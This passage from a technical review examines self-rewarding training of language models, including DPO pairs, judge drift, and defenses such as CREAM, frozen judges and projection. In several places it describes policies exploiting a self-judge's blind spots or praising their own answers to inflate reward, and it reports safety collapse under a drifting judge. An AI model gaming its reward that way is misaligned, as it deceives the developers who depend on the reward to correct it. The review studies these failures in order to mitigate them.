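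The same frozen model was much more useful when it answered narrower questions. The study's own method had it propose evidence that would favour one answer over another, then check whether that evidence was present. Gains ranged from 3.2 to 30.7 points, and humour detection improved by 6.4.

### What would carry over to token-level rewards

All these experiments gave each answer a single reward. Token-level rewards would fail in the same way if the judge regularly missed some kind of faulty token, the policy already wrote such tokens occasionally, and the judge's marks outweighed any check of the outcome. Judges miss many errors that people mark, so the first condition is likely to hold in many tasks.

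Spreading a verdict over tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did with a frozen self-judge, doesn't protect against a wrong verdict.

Self-praise might inflate rewards less if the judge marks separate passages instead of scoring the whole response. A sentence praising the answer can raise the advantage of every token under a response-level reward. If the judge marks errors, that sentence helps "Rome" only if it persuades the judge not to mark it. But token-level rewards give the policy more ways to earn reward, such as adding passages that the judge marks as good. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added component of a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

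No study seems to have trained a policy on a self-judge's token marks for long enough to see whether it collapses. The nearest evidence comes from other setups. In *CAPO*, too large a penalty on steps that an external judge marked as wrong led to longer solutions with worse final answers. In Shen and colleagues' programming experiment, accuracy rose and then collapsed when the teacher was given only the policy's own reasoning. This resembles the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts found, although here the scores came from the teacher's token probabilities rather than a judge's verdicts.

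A direct test could have people mark the errors at several points in training and record what share of them the judge still finds. This would be more informative than the gap between approval and accuracy, which can be small even when the judge misses a serious error. In "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889", one token in eight is wrong. If the judge accepts all eight, its approval rate is only 12.5 percentage points higher than the share of tokens that are right. With one wrong token in a 500-token solution, the gap would be 0.2 points, even if that token ruined the answer.

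## Repeated rounds of self-rewarding

Zhou's two-round experiment on school maths follows a loop from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
2. The same model gives each answer up to 5 points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
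3. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the prompt if their scores are equal.
4. A training algorithm makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.
5. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

As in Zhou's experiment, this is a live self-judge whose weights change only between rounds.

### Learning from pairs

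The algorithm in step 4 is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It needs only the pairs and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training:

margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here π(chosen) is the policy's probability for the whole chosen answer, and π_ref(chosen) is the reference model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.1.

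Suppose the judge prefers "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889" to the same sentence with "Rome", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.02. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the "Paris" answer to 0.04 and lowers that of the "Rome" answer to 0.005, the margin becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 4) = 0.21 and the loss falls to 0.59. The update is

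change in weights ∝ β × (1 − σ(margin)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Both answers begin with "The Eiffel Tower opened in", so the gradients for those words cancel exactly. But answers to open-ended prompts rarely share such a long opening, so DPO usually has the same credit assignment problem as GRPO.

DPO also ignores how far apart the scores were. It applies the same loss function to a pair scored 5 and 1 as to a pair scored 4.3 and 4, even though the judge could easily have got the order of the second pair wrong.

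### Results on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. The model then went through two rounds of the loop, with 3,964 pairs in one and 6,942 in the other. (The paper counts the initial training as the first of three iterations.)

| Measure | Initial training | After one round | After two rounds |
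|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 decided the win rates, so one language model was grading another that had been trained to score well with a judge. Answers also became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the results. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and again found that later versions did better.

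The judge's improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured against human rankings of answers written by people, while the loop requires the model to judge its own latest answers. Training on judging examples had also raised agreement with the human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-rewarding. The loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

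In a later test, the gains from self-rewarding nearly stopped after three rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training on the model's judgements of its own judgements, and uses the original loop on Llama 3 8B, with a control on answer length, as a baseline. The baseline's win rate rose from 22.9% to 34.9% over three rounds, but only to 35.5% in the fourth.

Small models may also judge poorly with the 5-point prompt. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B ranked only 31.9% of answer pairs correctly with this prompt, compared with 69.1% when they scored answers by the probability of "Yes". Many of the failures were ties. The loop would discard these, so they would waste data but not teach the model anything false.

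### How errors build up

If a judge ranks 80% of pairs correctly, training on its rankings teaches the model to prefer the worse answer in the other 20%. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that many such errors come from forcing a choice between answers of similar quality. They ran two rounds of self-rewarding on two models and tested them on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. Llama 2 7B's average score fell from 49.4% to 40.1%, while Llama 3's barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.7%. When the rewards came instead from an external reward model with access to the correct answers, Llama 2's average rose to 59.4%.

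These runs used the quantity inside the DPO formula, log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer), as the self-reward instead of a written score. The reference was the initial model. This reward is high for answers that earlier training made more likely, so a mistaken preference from one round can produce similar mistakes in the next.

The pairs also become less informative, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini score the pairs from a Llama 3.1 8B run. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gradients in the DPO update is at most a constant times the distance between these representations,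 so the updates shrink as the answers converge.

Smaller updates can explain why a model stops improving, but not why it gets worse. For it to get worse, the judge has to rank the weaker answer higher in some of the pairs, which probably happens more often when the two answers are close in quality.

Because training also changes how the model judges, a mislabelled preference pair can make it more likely both to write an error and to approve that error in the next round.

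### Separating bad labels from a drifting judge

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much damage this drift does. They define self-reward fidelity, which for yes-or-no verdicts is

fidelity = share of the policy's current answers on which the self-judge agrees with an outside judge

The outside judge was GPT-5. In the main experiments, four models went through three rounds of training on safety questions, some of which were requests for harmful help. Three improved. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that GPT-5 rated safe rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and its fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. But for Llama 3.2 3B, which started with a fidelity of 71.8%, the share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

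To separate the effect of bad labels from that of drift, Zhu and colleagues reversed a random share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct verdicts in the first round only, then trained two copies of the model on the same faulty labels. In the remaining two rounds, one copy judged its own answers as it trained, while a frozen copy of the original model judged the other's. The table shows how much the share of safe answers changed over those two rounds.

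| Fidelity of first-round labels | Live self-judge | Frozen self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | About 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 points | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 67.8% | −9.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 17.0% | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

At 72.1%, the faulty labels did little harm on their own, since the first round lowered the share of safe answers by only about half a point. Nearly all the later damage came from letting the judge change. This is the clearest evidence that a live self-judge can turn a small error into a large one. However, the verdicts were reversed at random, and a real self-judge's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. A frozen judge would repeat that pattern every round, so it might do worse than it did here.

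No single level of fidelity guarantees that a model will improve. The 8B model still ended 0.3 points above its starting level when its first-round labels had a fidelity of 80.6%, but it ended 6.1 points below that level when fidelity was 76.3%. The 3B model improved only when Zhu and colleagues corrected enough of its verdicts to raise fidelity to about 80%.

Fidelity can also mislead because it depends on how many answers are good. GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the 8B model's initial answers safe, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 89.9%, higher than the real judge's 84.8%. After the 3B model collapsed, its fidelity was 44.4%, almost the same as its share of safe answers, 45.4%. The two figures match when a judge rejects almost nothing or when about half of its rejections are wrong. A developer should therefore also check how many bad answers the judge catches.

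### Limiting the drift

Freezing the judge is the simplest remedy, but it also prevents the judge from improving. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called Projection Decoupling Defense, which lets the policy learn while limiting changes to its verdicts. At the start of each round, the method takes 16 fixed pairs of questions and answers and calculates the gradient of

log p("safe") − log p("unsafe")

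for each pair. Grad2Reward takes the gradient of a verdict with respect to the answer's embeddings, but here the gradient is with respect to the model's weights. It gives the directions in which a small change to the weights would alter the verdicts. During training, the method removes half of each update's component in those directions:

new update = update − 0.5 × (component that would alter the verdicts)

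The table shows the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B after three rounds. The share was 89.9% at the start. For the last column, Zhu and colleagues chose training prompts on which the self-judge often disagreed with GPT-5.

| Judge | Ordinary prompts | Prompts the judge handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Frozen | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Live, with projection | 91.9% | 85.2% |

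The frozen judge gave the best results when judgements were unreliable, and the live judge gave slightly better results when they were reliable. Projection ranked between them in both cases, though it beat the frozen judge by 2.3 points when Qwen2.5 7B trained on difficult prompts. These comparisons appear to rest on single runs, so differences of less than a point mean little.

On ordinary prompts, projection helped Llama 3.2 3B the most. The model finished with 84.4% safe answers, compared with 45.4% without projection, but this was still below the 88.6% it started with. With 16 pairs, projection added only 2.4% to the time per round.

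Projection removes changes to the judge whether they would improve it or harm it. Zhu and colleagues used labelled examples to measure how much of each it had removed from the 8B model's updates. On ordinary prompts, 45% of the removed part would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it. On difficult prompts, 15% would have improved it and 76% would have harmed it.

### Comparing versions of the model

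CREAM uses disagreement between versions of the model as a warning that its preferences are unreliable. The current model and its predecessor both rank five answers to each prompt. The consistency C is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, and the training loss is

loss = C × (DPO loss for the pair) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for the reversed pair)

If the two versions agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, C is 0.8. Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss is lowest when the margin is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so training doesn't push the model towards complete confidence in its own labels. The published algorithm averages C over all prompts, so it weakens training on every pair, not only the doubtful ones.

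With CREAM, Llama 2 7B reached an average of 50.5% instead of falling to 40.1%, and Llama 3 reached 83.4%. In Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments, CREAM also ended with more safe answers than the original loop in all eight tests that manipulated the prompts. But it did not prevent decline, and Llama 3.2 3B still fell to 56.4% on ordinary prompts.

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal preferences that change between them, but not errors they share. If both versions favour their own familiar phrasing, they will agree, and CREAM will give that preference more weight in training.

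*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* addresses the shrinking gap between answers instead. The rejected answer can come from the initial model if its answer is worse than the current model's. To find a better chosen answer, the method trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and has it write answers too. The current model judges all the answers, and the final update starts again from that model.

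Two rounds of this method took about as much computation as four of the original loop. Llama 3.1 8B trained with this method won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% with the original loop. Pairs with a wider gap in quality are probably easier to rank correctly. But the model being trained is still the judge, and nothing in the method corrects a preference that it applies to both old and new answers.

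### How long judging stays ahead of writing

Even if the judge doesn't deteriorate, its verdicts can stop being useful. Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-improvement on GSM8K with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Within two or three rounds, the answers that passed the filter were barely better than the full set. This happened at least as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones.

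The models' answers also became less varied. The chance that at least one sampled answer was correct went up when only a few were sampled, but went down when many were. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise correct answers that the model rarely wrote, so training removed them.

Some tasks had almost no gap to begin with. Filtering improved accuracy on trivia questions by less than one percentage point for every Qwen2 model tested. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering helped only the largest models. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller models apparently couldn't check a sudoku reliably, though checking one is easy in principle.

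When one model wrote and another judged, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the writer's. A policy that improves faster than its judge will therefore benefit less and less from the judge's verdicts.

The trivia result seems to conflict with a finding by Davidson and colleagues that models could confirm facts before they could produce them. In an additional test, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor confirm obscure facts. They could confirm better-known facts but not produce them, and could do both for the best-known. Self-rewarding on facts might therefore help only in the middle group. These models also had the easier task of rejecting false answers that they hadn't written.

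### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, make the theoretical case for repeated rounds. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability for it, not a written verdict. They first prove that a single round can fail when the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. Their main theorem then covers T rounds with n pairs each. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less:

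share of prompts ≲ 1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability the model gives its most likely answer. The influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With enough data per round, the model becomes confident in a single answer to most prompts, even if it starts out unsure.

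The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The ideal updated model is one that training can represent.
- In every round and for every prompt, the most likely answer has a probability of at least c.
- That answer's log-probability is always at least γ above the runner-up's.

Self-preference doesn't violate any of these assumptions. It may make the last two easier to meet, because a judge that favours familiar text makes likely answers more likely. But a developer also needs the most likely answer to be the best one. The theorem doesn't assume this, and self-preference can make it false.

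Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2, and that the reward has the same weight as the penalty for moving away from the current model. An ideal update then squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "Rome" rises to 0.94 after one round and 0.996 after two, which counts as success under the theorem.

Repetition also helps less than the formula suggests. The minimum probability c applies to the starting model too, so κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

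For long answers, the bound may be uninformative. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003. Even with γδ equal to 1, and ignoring the omitted factors, each round would need about 38,000 pairs before the bound fell below 100%, and Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000.

The analysis does explain how a model can improve without new information. If "Paris" starts at 60% and "Rome" at 40%, the same updates raise "Paris" to 69% after one round and 84% after two, so the model is right more often. Repeated rounds therefore help when the most likely answer is already right and hurt when it is wrong. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models became more likely to answer correctly within a few attempts but lost correct answers they had rarely written.
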